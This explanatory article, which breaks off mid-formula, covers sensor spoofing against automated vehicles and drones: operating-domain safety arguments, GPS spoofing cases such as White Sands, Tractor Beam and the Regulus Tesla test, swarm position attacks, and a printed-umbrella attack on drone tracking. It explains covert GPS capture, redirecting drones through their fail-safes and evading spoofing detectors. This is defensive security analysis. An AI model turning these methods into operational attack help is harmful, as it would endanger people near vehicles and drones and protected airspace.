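# Sensor spoofing and the operating domain of automated vehicles and drones

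## Operating domains, conditional guarantees and sensor spoofing

An automated vehicle or drone controls its own movement for part or all of a trip. It relies on readings from cameras, radar, satellite positioning receivers and often lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Engineers can usually show that such a machine is safe only under stated conditions, such as certain roads, speeds below a set limit and decent weather. They call this set of conditions the operational design domain (ODD), or operating domain for short.

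Sensor spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal or scene that it accepts as genuine. Researchers have mostly studied it as a way to send a vehicle off course or into an obstacle. It also undermines the safety claim less directly, because the machine uses its own sensors to determine whether it is inside its operating domain. An attacker who can falsify the readings can make the machine register that it is inside the domain when it is outside, where the evidence for its safety does not apply.

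### The operating domain

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineers' association SAE International, provides the usual definition for road vehicles. It defines an operating domain as the conditions in which a driving automation system or one of its features is specifically designed to work. These conditions can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

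One example in the document is a system that drives only on motorways with controlled access, in slow traffic, in fair weather, and on a well-maintained road with good lane markings and no construction work. The system works as designed only when all of these conditions hold, so a sunny motorway with slow traffic is outside the domain if the lane lines have worn away.

The same document sorts automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (able to drive wherever a typically skilled human could), and the levels differ in who checks the domain. At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver supervises throughout and decides when the feature should be on. A Level 3 system does all the driving inside its domain but requires a person who can take over when asked. A Level 4 system does not need that person. SAE International expects Level 3 and Level 4 systems to monitor their own domain limits and to block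 operation outside them. The domain check is the process by which a system determines from its sensor readings whether it is inside its domain. In a Level 2 car, the driver makes that judgment instead, which matters when interpreting experiments that fool such a car.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has borrowed the idea. Its definition, quoted by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, follows the SAE wording closely but applies to an "AI/ML constituent", the machine-learning part of a larger system. EASA uses a separate term, operational domain, for the system as a whole. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a tabular language for specifying both, on the grounds that developers have had no further guidance. Dario and colleagues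 work with software that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. Engineers can define its domain by position, speed and weather, or by properties of the image itself, such as brightness and contrast, and the two descriptions do not always match.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that any written domain is an approximation. Even when the range of a single parameter is easy to state, the way parameters depend on one another can be almost impossible to define in advance. Weyns and Andersson (2023) argue in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* that all software has an operating domain by virtue of its design, whether or not anyone has written it down. The written domain can therefore differ from the conditions under which the machine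 really works, and some attacks exploit the difference.

### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

SAE International uses the term "fallback" for the response required when a vehicle leaves its operating domain or breaks down. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3, the system asks the person to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4, the system must perform the fallback itself. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless vehicle in a city centre suffers a failure, turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help. For a drone, the fallback may be a landing.

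In practice, the domain check assesses conditions over time with some tolerance, so not every lapse triggers a fallback. A Level 3 motorway system that requires visible lane lines, for example, may cross a short stretch where they are obscured, relying on its map, its other sensors or the car ahead. It asks the driver to take over only if the lines stay obscured for longer.

A stopped vehicle is not necessarily safe. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) distinguish the minimal risk condition from the minimal risk manoeuvre that leads to it, and point out that the manoeuvre can itself be unsafe. In earlier simulations by several of the same researchers, a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it, a fallback that could count as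 unsafe under their assumptions. Their work concerns remote driving, but the same concern applies when an attacker triggers an unnecessary fallback.

### What the guarantee covers

The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* divides the safety case for an automated vehicle into three parts. Developers must show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing over to a human or by achieving a minimal risk condition. EASA also treats assurance as conditional, describing it as evidence that a system "performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain".

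A little notation makes the structure easier to see. Let *x* be the true state of affairs: where the vehicle is, how fast it is going, the weather, the road, everything nearby. Let *D* be the operating domain, as a set of such states. The conditional guarantee is then:

*if x ∈ D, the system stays safe.*

The system's only information about *x* is the readings *y*, which depend on *x*, sensor error and any signal from an attacker. The domain check is a function *c* that takes *y* and returns "inside" or "outside". If *c*(*y*) is "outside", the system starts its fallback; otherwise it continues operating.

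The York demonstrations now become three premises:

1. If *x* ∈ *D*, normal operation is safe.
2. If *c*(*y*) = inside, then *x* ∈ *D*.
3. If *c*(*y*) = outside, the fallback reaches a safe state.

Together, the three premises guarantee safety whatever *x* is. If the check returns "inside", the vehicle is in its domain by premise 2 and therefore safe by premise 1. If it returns "outside", premise 3 guarantees safety. The argument is valid, and it depends on unspoofed readings mainly through premise 2, though a fallback that steers by the same sensors needs them too.

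Suppose an attacker can give a vehicle outside its domain exactly the readings it would receive in some ordinary state inside the domain. Then no function *c* can be right in both cases, because its input is the same in both. Better software cannot solve this problem. Telling the two cases apart requires an additional reading that the attacker cannot match, which is the argument for redundant sensors.

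There are four combinations of the true state and the answer of the check.

| True state | Answer of the check | Name | What the system does | Does the proof of "if *x* ∈ *D*, safe" cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside *D* | Inside | Correct acceptance | Operates normally | Yes |
| Inside *D* | Outside | False rejection | Starts a needless fallback | No: safety rests on the fallback |
| Outside *D* | Inside | False acceptance | Operates normally | No, and neither does the fallback |
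| Outside *D* | Outside | Correct rejection | Starts a needed fallback | No: safety rests on the fallback |

The proof concerns normal operation inside the domain, so it applies only to the top row. False acceptance is the worst of the four cases. The guarantee's condition is then false, so the guarantee does not apply and cannot be broken, but the vehicle carries on as if it did apply. False rejection is also dangerous, because an attacker can use it to stop a vehicle on a motorway or bring down a drone.

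Designers have to trade the two errors against each other. Christensen and colleagues build a domain from recorded operating conditions that are known to lie inside it, which they call anchor points. Each anchor point *i* gives a new condition *x* an affinity α<sub>i</sub>(*x*) between 0 and 1, which falls off with distance. The affinities combine into one score:

α(*x*) = 1 − ∏<sub>i</sub> (1 − α<sub>i</sub>(*x*))

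The condition counts as inside the domain if α(*x*) is at least a threshold ζ. Suppose two anchor points give 0.5 and 0.4. The score is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, which passes a threshold of 0.6 but fails one of 0.8. Raising ζ reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Christensen and colleagues set ζ using held-out samples from inside the domain and a documented "false-exclusion budget", an allowance for false rejections. They also narrow the reach of the anchor points until every recorded condition from outside the domain scores below the threshold.

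This approach handles naturally occurring conditions carefully. But a running system has to compute the score from measured values, and a false measurement near an anchor point scores just as high as a true one.

### Spoofing, jamming and ordinary error

Readings can also be wrong without an attacker, because lenses get dirty, instruments drift, and every measurement carries noise. Engineers can estimate the size and frequency of these errors from ordinary driving or flying. If the errors of different sensors are largely independent, combining the readings into one estimate (sensor fusion) reduces the error. But an attacker chooses the error, including its direction and timing, and can target whichever reading determines *c*(*y*). The false acceptance rate measured in ordinary use therefore puts no limit on the rate under attack.

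Jamming drowns out a signal so that the sensor gets no usable reading. In *SoK*, a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) class it as denial of service, an attack on the availability of the measurement. Spoofing attacks the measurement's integrity by making the sensor deliver wrong readings that look legitimate. The difference matters for a domain check because software can notice a missing reading, and a cautious design will treat the gap as grounds for a fallback. Jamming a vehicle inside its domain therefore tends to produce a false rejection. A well-made spoofed reading leaves no such gap, and spoofing can cause either a false rejection or a false acceptance.

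Xiao and colleagues treat a sensor as a function *y* = *f*(*x*) from a physical quantity to a measurement, and trace its weaknesses to responses its designers did not intend. Some of these responses are to signals of the right physical type but the wrong strength or frequency. Very bright light, for example, can saturate an optical sensor and keep its output at the maximum. Others are to signals of a different physical type, as when sound makes the tiny mechanical parts of a motion sensor resonate. Many attacks that exploit these responses have worked only in laboratories, and Xiao and colleagues note that some researchers doubt they are practical elsewhere.

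Their survey leaves out physical adversarial examples, which are objects or patterns made to mislead the software that interprets a scene, because they don't exploit a weakness in the sensor. For example, a camera accurately records a false lane line on the asphalt, and the error occurs when the software takes it for a real lane boundary. Spoofing in the broad sense includes both false signals and false scenes. Better sensor hardware might keep out stray light or sound, but it would still record the false line for the software to misread.

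### What an attacker can falsify

If the motorway system from the SAE example is also restricted to approved stretches of road, an attacker could target this explicit condition of its domain by falsifying the car's satellite position. The car then computes that it is on an approved motorway when it is on a country road. Here *x* lies outside *D* but *c*(*y*) = inside, which is false acceptance as defined in the table. A false position outside the boundary can also force a fallback when the car is on an approved road.

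An attacker could instead break an unwritten assumption. The domain requires good lane markings but does not specify that they must be real, presumably because that seemed obvious. False markings therefore meet the condition as written, and a check for clear lines will return "inside" even though the car is outside the conditions in which it actually works. This is a false acceptance if *D* stands for those conditions, but not if it stands for the written definition. Weyns and Andersson hold that the domain belongs to the design rather than the document, so on their view it is one.

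The remaining possibility is that an attacker deceives perception while every listed condition holds. The road, speed, weather and lane markings really do meet the requirements, but the attacker makes the lidar miss a stopped car ahead. The domain check correctly returns "inside", and the vehicle crashes anyway. This is a worse problem for the guarantee than false acceptance, because *x* ∈ *D* is true and the system is not safe, so the guarantee as stated is false. Its defenders can reply that *D* always tacitly included a condition such as "nobody is interfering with the sensors". That makes the guarantee true again, but the domain check must now verify this condition too, using only the sensors.

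Dario and colleagues make a related distinction in their study of machine learning faults. They separate inputs outside the operating domain, inputs inside it that differ from the training data, and inputs on which the model fails regardless of how familiar they look. They warn that a monitor that checks only the operating conditions may miss failures inside the domain. An attacker who deceives the perception system causes such failures deliberately.

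Most published attacks break an unstated assumption or deceive perception, and do not target a dedicated domain monitor. Experiments typically measure how a vehicle steers, brakes or fails to brake on false evidence, and researchers seldom have a separate check on road type or weather to test. The effect on a domain check therefore has to be inferred, though the inference is fairly natural where the check would read the same sensor. False satellite positions come closest to an attack on the check itself, because position is a named condition for any vehicle or drone with a geographic limit.

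## Drones misled about where they are

Most drones that fly a route by themselves find their position by satellite. The American Global Positioning System (GPS) is the most widely used of several such systems, and Russia operates another called GLONASS. A receiver cannot query the satellites, so it must rely on whatever signals reach its antenna.

### How a receiver computes its position

Each satellite broadcasts its own orbit and the time at which the signal left. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light, *c*, which is about 300 metres per microsecond. The result would be the distance to the satellite if the receiver's clock were perfect. In practice the clock is off by some unknown amount *b*, so engineers call the measurement a pseudorange:

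ρ<sub>i</sub> = ‖s<sub>i</sub> − p‖ + c·b + e<sub>i</sub>

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the position of satellite *i*, p is the position of the receiver, and e<sub>i</sub> collects smaller errors such as atmospheric delay. The four unknowns are the three coordinates of p and the clock error *b*, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. A clock error of one microsecond adds the same 300 metres to every pseudorange, so the receiver can solve for the error and remove it.

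Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Tractor Beam* that GPS satellites transmit an encrypted signal for the military and a civil signal with neither encryption nor authentication. Kumar, Kasbekar and Maity (2022) add in *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* that the civil signal's format is public and that the signal is so faint when it reaches a receiver that a nearby transmitter can overpower it. Digital signatures in the satellite messages would make the signal harder to imitate, but the ordinary civil GPS signal in these experiments had none.

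To forge a position p′, an attacker gives each imitation signal the delay it would have at p′. The resulting pseudoranges agree with one another, so a receiver that uses extra satellites to check for inconsistencies will find none. If one transmitter sends all the imitations, they reach the receiver with the same added delay, which becomes part of *b* in the equation. Every receiver that locks onto the transmitter therefore computes the same p′, regardless of the receiver's true position.

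An attacker can take over a receiver overtly or covertly. In an overt capture, the false signal overpowers the real one. The receiver loses its lock, searches for some tens of seconds, and then locks onto the false signal. In a covert capture, the attacker aligns the false signal with the real one at the target's antenna and then makes the false signal slightly stronger, so the receiver follows it without losing its lock. This is much harder because the attacker has to know precisely where the target is.

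### Geofences and the false airport

A geofence is a map of forbidden zones, such as airports, that a drone's software compares with its position. It is about the plainest domain check there is. If p̂ is the position the drone computes and *F* is the set of forbidden zones, then:

*c*(*y*) = "inside" if p̂ ∉ F, and "outside" if p̂ ∈ F.

In this section, a drone's operating domain is the airspace where it is permitted to fly. The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, introduced geofencing in 2013. A drone with an enforced geofence would not take off in a restricted zone. If it reached one in flight, it would stop at the boundary or land.

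In 2016, people in central Moscow complained that their navigation apps placed them somewhere else. The blogger Grigory Bakunov filled a backpack with GPS and GLONASS devices and rode around the Kremlin on a Segway for three hours. According to The Moscow Times' *The Kremlin Eats GPS for Breakfast*, the position his devices reported jumped to the middle of Vnukovo airport, roughly 30 kilometres to the southwest, and his map of the interference centred on the Kremlin. Bakunov guessed that the target was drones, since a false position at an airport would trigger their geofences, but he had no drone with him to test this.

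C4ADS's *Above Us Only Stars* (2019) extended the evidence from one morning to almost three years. The American non-profit, which analyses data on conflict, searched the positions that ships broadcast to avoid collisions for ships at sea that reported being at a civilian airport. It counted 9,883 suspected instances between February 2016 and November 2018, affecting 1,311 vessels.

C4ADS counted an instance each time a vessel reported a false airport position, and none of the 9,883 instances came from a drone. The Moscow Times' *Russia Tricks GPS Signals to Hide Putin's Location, Report Says* misdescribes them as 9,883 "spoofing operations". One transmission can falsify the position of every ship in range, so the total depends heavily on how many ships are nearby. The two places with the most instances, Gelendzhik (4,659) and Sochi (2,506), are both close to busy ports.

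The anti-drone purpose is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Drone geofences forbid flight at airports, and it is hard to think of another reason to make receivers report airport positions. C4ADS also found that the false signals clustered around protected government sites, and that short episodes in remote places such as Arkhangelsk and Kerch coincided with visits by President Putin. However, C4ADS searched for ships that reported airport positions, which partly explains why all its ships appeared at airports. The same investigation also traced false signals to a Russian airbase in Syria, using a receiver on the International Space Station. Those signals carried blank or invalid navigation data and no airport position. Neither the ship data nor Bakunov's ride shows a drone responding to false signals.

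Noh and colleagues cite a 2015 demonstration in which Lin Huang and Qing Yang forced a DJI drone to land by giving it a false position in a no-fly zone. The drone was in permitted airspace, so this was a false rejection.

The same comparison fails in the other direction. If a drone is over an airport but computes a position in open countryside, then p̂ ∉ F and the geofence returns "inside". None of the earlier attacks that Noh and colleagues review demonstrates this false acceptance, so the claim rests on the logic of the check, which leaves little doubt where the software uses only the satellite position. The drone's own operator may have the clearest motive, which is to fly where the geofence forbids it.

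### Replacing the enforced zones with warnings

DJI has since stopped enforcing many of these zones. DJI (2025) announced that the former restricted zones in the United States would become "enhanced warning zones" from 13 January 2025, using official data from the Federal Aviation Administration. The pilot now gets an alert in the app and decides what to do. DJI had made the same change in the United Kingdom and several European Union countries, including Belgium, Germany and France, from January 2024, and scheduled the remaining EU countries for January 2025. The company reasoned that regulators now publish their own zones and can identify drones remotely, and that the operator bears the final responsibility.

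The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, an American group that campaigns for more robust satellite navigation, objected strongly in *DJI removes drone geofencing in U.S. endangering us all* (2025). The article points out that guards have long protected people and places by making their location look like an airport to passing drones. The change defeats this defence because a drone that only displays a warning will fly on. The foundation also complains that DJI made the change only in the United States, which does not match DJI's account of the European changes.

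The objection is right about the mechanism. A false airport defends a site by causing false rejections, so it works only if the drone's software acts on them. It was always a poor defence, because it did nothing against drones without an enforced geofence and, as ships in the Black Sea found, it gave everyone else false positions too. The loss of the geofence's ordinary function, which was to keep careless pilots away from real airports, is more serious.

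DJI's change leaves the pilot, rather than the software, to check that the drone is within its operating domain, much as a Level 2 car leaves that check to the driver. A pilot who can see the drone over a field can disregard a false airport warning. But the warnings still depend on the drone's satellite-derived position, so spoofing can also prevent a warning from appearing, which is harder for the pilot to notice.

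### The White Sands test

In 2012, a team from the University of Texas showed that false GPS signals could move a drone as well as make it land. A few months earlier, Iran had claimed to have captured an American spy drone by GPS spoofing. The team thought the claim highly questionable because such a drone should have been using the encrypted military signal. But civil drones had no such protection, and Congress had just told regulators to plan for them in American airspace.

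*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the test, held on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. The target was a Hornet Mini, an unmanned helicopter about five feet long, of a kind that police forces used. It hovered automatically about 60 feet above the ground (50 feet in the university's own account), some 620 metres from the transmitter. The team covertly captured the helicopter's receiver with false signals that matched the real ones to within metres at its antenna.

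They then made the receiver report that the aircraft was rising, so the autopilot flew down to hold its height. Normally it would stop correcting once the readings showed the right height, but the attacker controlled the readings, and descending did not change them. According to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), a safety pilot took over just before the aircraft would have hit the ground.

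The Hornet Mini measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the vertical position from GPS. But its navigation software combined the altimeter reading with a prediction of the aircraft's position, and that prediction used the vertical speed from GPS. The false speed was enough to bring the aircraft down. A designer who read only the list of sensors might have concluded that the height measurement was safe from GPS spoofing.

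Shepard and colleagues report that they could push the aircraft about for short periods in all three dimensions and could easily have made it crash. But to steer it accurately over a distance, they would have had to know its true position continuously and model both its autopilot and its intended path.

Accounts also differ on how representative the aircraft was. Shepard and colleagues write that they made no special alterations and flew it in its "as sold" configuration. Rees (2012) reports in the trade press article *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* that the manufacturer, Adaptive Flight, equipped all its products with a mode for flying without GPS, and that this mode was off during the test so that the aircraft would rely on GPS. The two accounts are compatible if the mode was a setting and nobody modified the aircraft, but "as sold" gives a rather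 different impression. The test showed that a drone relying on civil GPS could be brought down, but left open whether the Hornet Mini could be with all its protections.

The other mode may not have helped. An aircraft has to detect that GPS is unreliable before it can switch away from it, and a covert capture removes the most obvious sign, the loss of signal. Shepard and colleagues therefore recommended detection together with a fallback that does not need GPS. They wanted regulators to require "spoof-resistant" navigation on non-recreational civil drones above 18 pounds. To qualify, a system would have to either be unaffected by the attack or detect it in each of four standard scenarios. Such a rule gives assurance only against attacks like those four. It would also have exempted the Hornet Mini, which weighed about 10 pounds.

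### Using the fail-safe to redirect a drone

Earlier researchers had proposed detecting an overt capture by watching for the loss of lock. Noh and colleagues found that the consumer drones they studied handled a lost signal as a routine event, because drones often lose satellites between tall buildings. The drones entered a fail-safe mode, a form of fallback, and waited for the signal to return, and some then accepted whatever signal came next.

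The work was defensive. Jamming can stop a hostile drone, but a drone carrying explosives then hovers or lands in the place the guards want to protect. Noh and colleagues looked for a way to lead it elsewhere, which they call safe-hijacking. They sorted drones by what the fail-safe does and measured how much each drone's actual direction of travel differed from the intended one.

| Type | When GPS fails | When a GPS signal returns | Drone | Largest error in direction |
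|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Hovers without GPS | Hovers using GPS | DJI Phantom 3 Standard | About 19° |
| I | Hovers without GPS | Hovers using GPS | DJI Phantom 4 | Under 3° |
| II | Hovers without GPS | Resumes its planned route | Parrot Bebop 2 | 10° |
| III | Hovers without GPS | Stays in fail-safe until the pilot acts | 3DR Solo | Under 9° (simulation only) |
| IV | Lands | Not applicable | None found | None |

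The principle for Type I is the same as at White Sands. If a hovering drone's false position drifts east, the drone flies west to correct for it. A Type II drone goes back to its route, so a false position to one side makes it turn towards where the route appears to be. Noh and colleagues ran ten field trials on each of the two Phantoms and the Bebop, with government approval. The angular errors are small enough to be useful. Over 100 metres of travel, an error of 19° puts the drone about 33 metres to one side of the intended line, and an error of 3° puts it about 5 metres to one side.

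The Solo was harder to redirect because an overt capture triggered its fail-safe, which stopped it from using GPS, so later false signals had no effect. Redirecting it would take a covert capture, in which the false positions stayed close enough to the motion measured by its inertial sensors to avoid triggering the fail-safe. Noh and colleagues showed this only in a simulator running the drone's flight software. This is the weakest evidence among their results, but it suggests that attackers can exploit a tolerance meant for accidental errors.

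These experiments bear on the third premise of the safety argument, that the fallback reaches a safe state. Hovering is a sensible response to a lost signal, but it stops being safe when the drone ends the hover because of a new, unverified signal or keeps hovering relative to a false position. The Solo's fail-safe is better in this respect, but it leaves the drone in mid-air until a pilot intervenes, even if the real signal returns seconds later.

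The redirection experiments also fill part of the gap in the evidence on geofences. The attacker chooses the reported position and needs to shift it only slightly to make the drone move. A drone hovering just outside an airport could therefore cross the boundary while its reported position stayed in permitted airspace. Nobody tested this against an active geofence, but the experiments demonstrated the capabilities it would require.

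Noh and colleagues doubt that stricter detection would solve the problem for consumer drones. Reflections from buildings disturb satellite signals so often in cities that a drone that reacted to every anomaly would keep interrupting its own flight. They suggest instead a traffic management system on the ground, which would store each drone's registered route and detect when the drone left it. This works to the extent that the system tracks the drone independently of the drone's own GPS.

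### A drone that did not accept the false signals

Three years later, Kumar and colleagues got a different result with a newer drone, the DJI Mavic 2 Pro. They sent it false GPS signals, not synchronised to the real ones, that gave its location as Mumbai, nearly 1,200 kilometres away across India. The phone attached to the drone's controller accepted the signals and showed its location as Mumbai, but the drone did not accept them, and outdoors it recorded its true starting point as its home location.

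Kumar and colleagues conclude that DJI has patched the weakness that earlier papers exploited, but they had no access to the firmware and say they are assuming a countermeasure. Alternatively, the drone may have resisted the attack because it also used GLONASS, which the attack did not imitate. Noh and colleagues had found that their Phantom 4 would not lock onto false GPS signals until they interfered with GLONASS as well. The indoor part of the Mavic test counts against this explanation, because the drone still did not accept the false signals when no real GPS or GLONASS signals reached the equipment. A countermeasure therefore seems more likely, though no one outside DJI knows what it is.

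The test covered one drone and the cruder form of attack. Kumar and colleagues left synchronised signals, the kind used to capture the Hornet Mini, to future work. Still, their result shows that the findings of the Phantom experiments do not apply to every later DJI drone. They also note that most of the recent successful attacks they list took place indoors or against drones that were hovering or on the ground, the easiest conditions for an attacker.

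### One false position in a swarm

Defences for a single drone often ignore position errors below about 10 metres, because ordinary GPS errors can be that large. This tolerance is usually harmless for one drone with open space around it, but Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) show in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* that it can be dangerous in a swarm, where each drone steers by the positions the others report.

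A typical control algorithm gives each drone a velocity that is the sum of several parts. One part points towards the destination, another pushes the drone away from obstacles and neighbours, and a third pulls it back towards neighbours that have drifted off. In an example with invented numbers, a drone near an obstacle is pushed away from it at 1 metre per second and pulled towards a neighbour on the far side of it at 0.6, so it moves away from the obstacle at 0.4. If the neighbour reports a false position several metres further off and the pull grows to 1.2, the drone moves towards the obstacle at 0.2. Collisions arise in this way, and their cause is hard to trace because the crashed drone's own sensors were not spoofed.

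Yao and colleagues wrote two programs that search for such collisions by simulating different attacks. They shifted one drone's reported position by 5 or 10 metres and ran 100 missions for each combination of shift and swarm size. Without an attack, no mission ended in a collision. The table gives the percentage of missions in which the better program found at least one successful attack, for two published control algorithms named after their authors.

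| Algorithm | False shift | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

Larger swarms fared worse, because they are denser and leave less room for error. An attack counted as successful if a drone other than the spoofed one collided or stopped making progress. The percentages come from a systematic search by a program that can rerun the same mission many times, and the attacker in the model knows the control algorithm, the route and the obstacle's position. They are therefore not the odds that an arbitrary attack will succeed. Yao and colleagues also left out wind and other disturbances, and changed the position in software without transmitting any signals.

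The first of the study's two programs found workable attacks in 48.8% of missions with the Vicsek algorithm and in none with Olfati-Saber. With the improved program, Olfati-Saber proved to be the more vulnerable algorithm. A developer who had used only the first program could have wrongly declared Olfati-Saber resistant.

The result also poses a problem for conditional guarantees. Each drone may have a sound guarantee that it is safe as long as its position error stays below 10 metres, and each drone's domain check may correctly accept a 5-metre error. The swarm can still crash even when every drone meets its condition, because the guarantee for a single drone does not account for neighbours that change course in response to its errors.

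### A camera drone drawn in by an umbrella

A drone can also misjudge its position relative to a person, with no satellite involved. Many consumer drones can follow someone by camera. The software draws a box around the person in the image, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attack this method with a printed umbrella. When the person opens it towards the drone, the pattern makes the software shrink the box to a small part of the umbrella. A smaller box normally means the person is further away, so the drone comes closer.

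An object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. If the pattern shrinks the box to a fraction *r* of its proper width and height, the drone restores the original size by moving from distance *d* to *r*·*d*. With *r* = 0.5, a drone following at 12 metres settles at 6. To draw the drone all the way to the target, *r* has to keep falling as the drone approaches, and Xie and colleagues designed a nested pattern that does this.

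They tested the umbrellas on four tracking models whose workings they knew, at starting distances from 6 to 12 metres. For safety, a person carried the drone forward by hand until the box had returned to its original size. Every run ended within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, although the shortest starting distances were already within that range. The designs differed more at 0.5 metres, close enough for a collision. The ordinary patterns never brought the drone that close with any of the four models, while the nested pattern, which they tried on two of the models, did so every time.

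Knowing the model helps an attacker a great deal. In video tests, Xie and colleagues' nested patterns had an average score of only 4.0% against a model they were not designed for. Simpler patterns, which look somewhat like a standing person, scored 13.1%. The team still reports that umbrellas worked on three commercial drones whose software they could not inspect, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, and that the demonstrations ended in capture or a crash. In one flight, the Mini 4 Pro was descending at 2.5 metres per second and moving forward at 5 while its tracking box sat on a small patch of the umbrella. Because these were real flights of recent products, they are stronger evidence of practical danger than the laboratory percentages.

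The umbrella attack can succeed when the light is good and the person is in view at a normal distance. The domain check then correctly returns "inside", as it can during the lidar attack that hides a stopped car.

Xie and colleagues also tested the umbrella against defences that look for inconsistencies in the tracking. PercepGuard checks whether the box moves and changes shape as a pedestrian's would. It detected 60.7% of basic attacks but only 2.8% once they had designed the pattern to evade it. VOGUES compares the box with a separate detector's output and with the person's posture. It caught 52.4% of the adapted attacks, but an ordinary umbrella also set it off 66.3% of the time, so a drone that acted on its alarms would often stop following people carrying ordinary umbrellas.

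## Cars given a false position

In June 2019, Regulus Cyber, an Israeli company that sells protection for vehicle sensors, announced it had used false GPS signals to make a Tesla Model 3 leave a motorway in the wrong place. The car was running Navigate on Autopilot, a feature that guides it from on-ramp to off-ramp, changing lanes and taking interchanges while the driver supervises. According to Carrier Management (2019), the car was three miles from its planned exit and holding a steady speed in the middle of its lane when the test began. It reacted as if the exit were 500 feet away, slowing abruptly, turning on its indicator and leaving the motorway.

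CarBuzz's *Look What Hackers Did To This Tesla Model 3* adds that the car slowed from 59 to 15 miles per hour and turned into an emergency stopping area. The article describes the real exit only as "over a mile away".

### The dispute over the Regulus test

Tesla dismissed the announcement as "simply a for-profit company's attempt to use Tesla's name to mislead the public" and said it had no safety concerns about the claims. Regulus did have something to sell, but Tesla had replied in more detail to an earlier Regulus test on a Model S. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Tesla Model S and Model 3 Prove Vulnerable to GPS Spoofing Attacks* reproduces that reply. In it, Tesla accepted that spoofing can affect any product that uses public GPS and said it was taking steps towards safeguards. It thought the worst effects would be a slightly raised or lowered suspension and a wrong route during manual driving,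 and pointed out that Regulus had not tested Autopilot. The Model 3 test did use Autopilot, so this reassurance does not apply to it. Tesla's remaining argument is that drivers must be ready to take over and can always override the feature with the wheel or the brakes.

Regulus gave two versions of what the driver did. *Hackers Do the Dirty to Another Tesla Model 3* (The Truth About Cars, 2019) quotes Regulus as saying that his hands were on his lap, and that by the time he took the wheel it was too late to get back onto the motorway safely. Earlier that month, Regulus had told a US government advisory board that its employee was frightened "while holding the wheel" and could regain control, according to *We spoofed a Tesla and really scared our co-worker!* (RNT Foundation, 2019). Regulus spoofed the car several times, so the two versions may describe different runs. The difference matters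 because a Level 2 feature depends on the driver to catch its mistakes, and a driver with his hands on his lap is not supervising as Tesla requires.

Critics also objected that Regulus had fixed the spoofing antenna to the car's own roof. Colin Bird-Martinez, an analyst at IHS Markit, told Carrier Management that any reasonably alert motorist would notice it, and that the car had only braked and taken a different road. Regulus replied that the antenna was there to keep the false signals away from other vehicles. The technology site Ars Technica accepted this point in an article excerpted in the RNT Foundation's *Spoofing a Tesla* (2019). The same effect was possible without the antenna, it argued, but producing it that way would have been irresponsible and probably illegal. It still judged the implications "wildly overstated". (The foundation discloses that Regulus is a member.)

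The antenna therefore doesn't invalidate the result, but the test doesn't show how easily an attacker could do the same from another vehicle. The test also showed less control over the car than the headlines implied. Carrier Management reports that Teslas do not use GPS or maps to steer. The false position seems to have changed the point at which the car tried to exit, while its other sensors still guided it along the road surface.

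The earlier Model S test came closer to making a domain check give the wrong result. According to CarBuzz, the false positions did not affect how the car drove, but its air suspension changed unexpectedly because the car selected a setting for a road it was not on. None of these accounts describes an attempt to use false positions to make a motorway-only feature available on an ordinary road.

Curtis Kexiong Zeng, who studied spoofed navigation in 2018, told Carrier Management that the danger depends on which manoeuvres a car can make from its GPS position without the driver, so it generally grows with the level of automation. In his study, 38 of 40 participants followed false directions to the wrong place, so drivers are evidently poor at noticing false directions, though they may be good at noticing a sudden swerve.

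### Why fusion was expected to help

A Level 4 car cannot count on a driver to notice either. It also needs a much more precise position, because it follows lanes stored in a detailed map and must know where it is to within centimetres. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, describe the usual solution, which combines three sources:

- GPS gives a position on the globe, but reflections and atmospheric delays degrade it.
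- An inertial measurement unit senses acceleration and rotation, from which software can work out how far the car has moved since the last estimate.
- A lidar locator matches the current laser scan to the stored map. Rain, fog or an outdated map can make the match worse.

Engineers expected this combination to defeat GPS spoofing because an attacker who falsifies one source leaves the other two intact. The lidar locator especially should keep correcting the estimate toward the true position.

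Most systems combine the sources with a Kalman filter. The filter first predicts the car's position from its previous state and the inertial readings. It then corrects the prediction with each new reading, giving more weight to whichever of the two has the smaller expected error. In one dimension, if x is the predicted position and z is the GPS reading, the new estimate is:

x + K(z − x), where K = P/(P + R)

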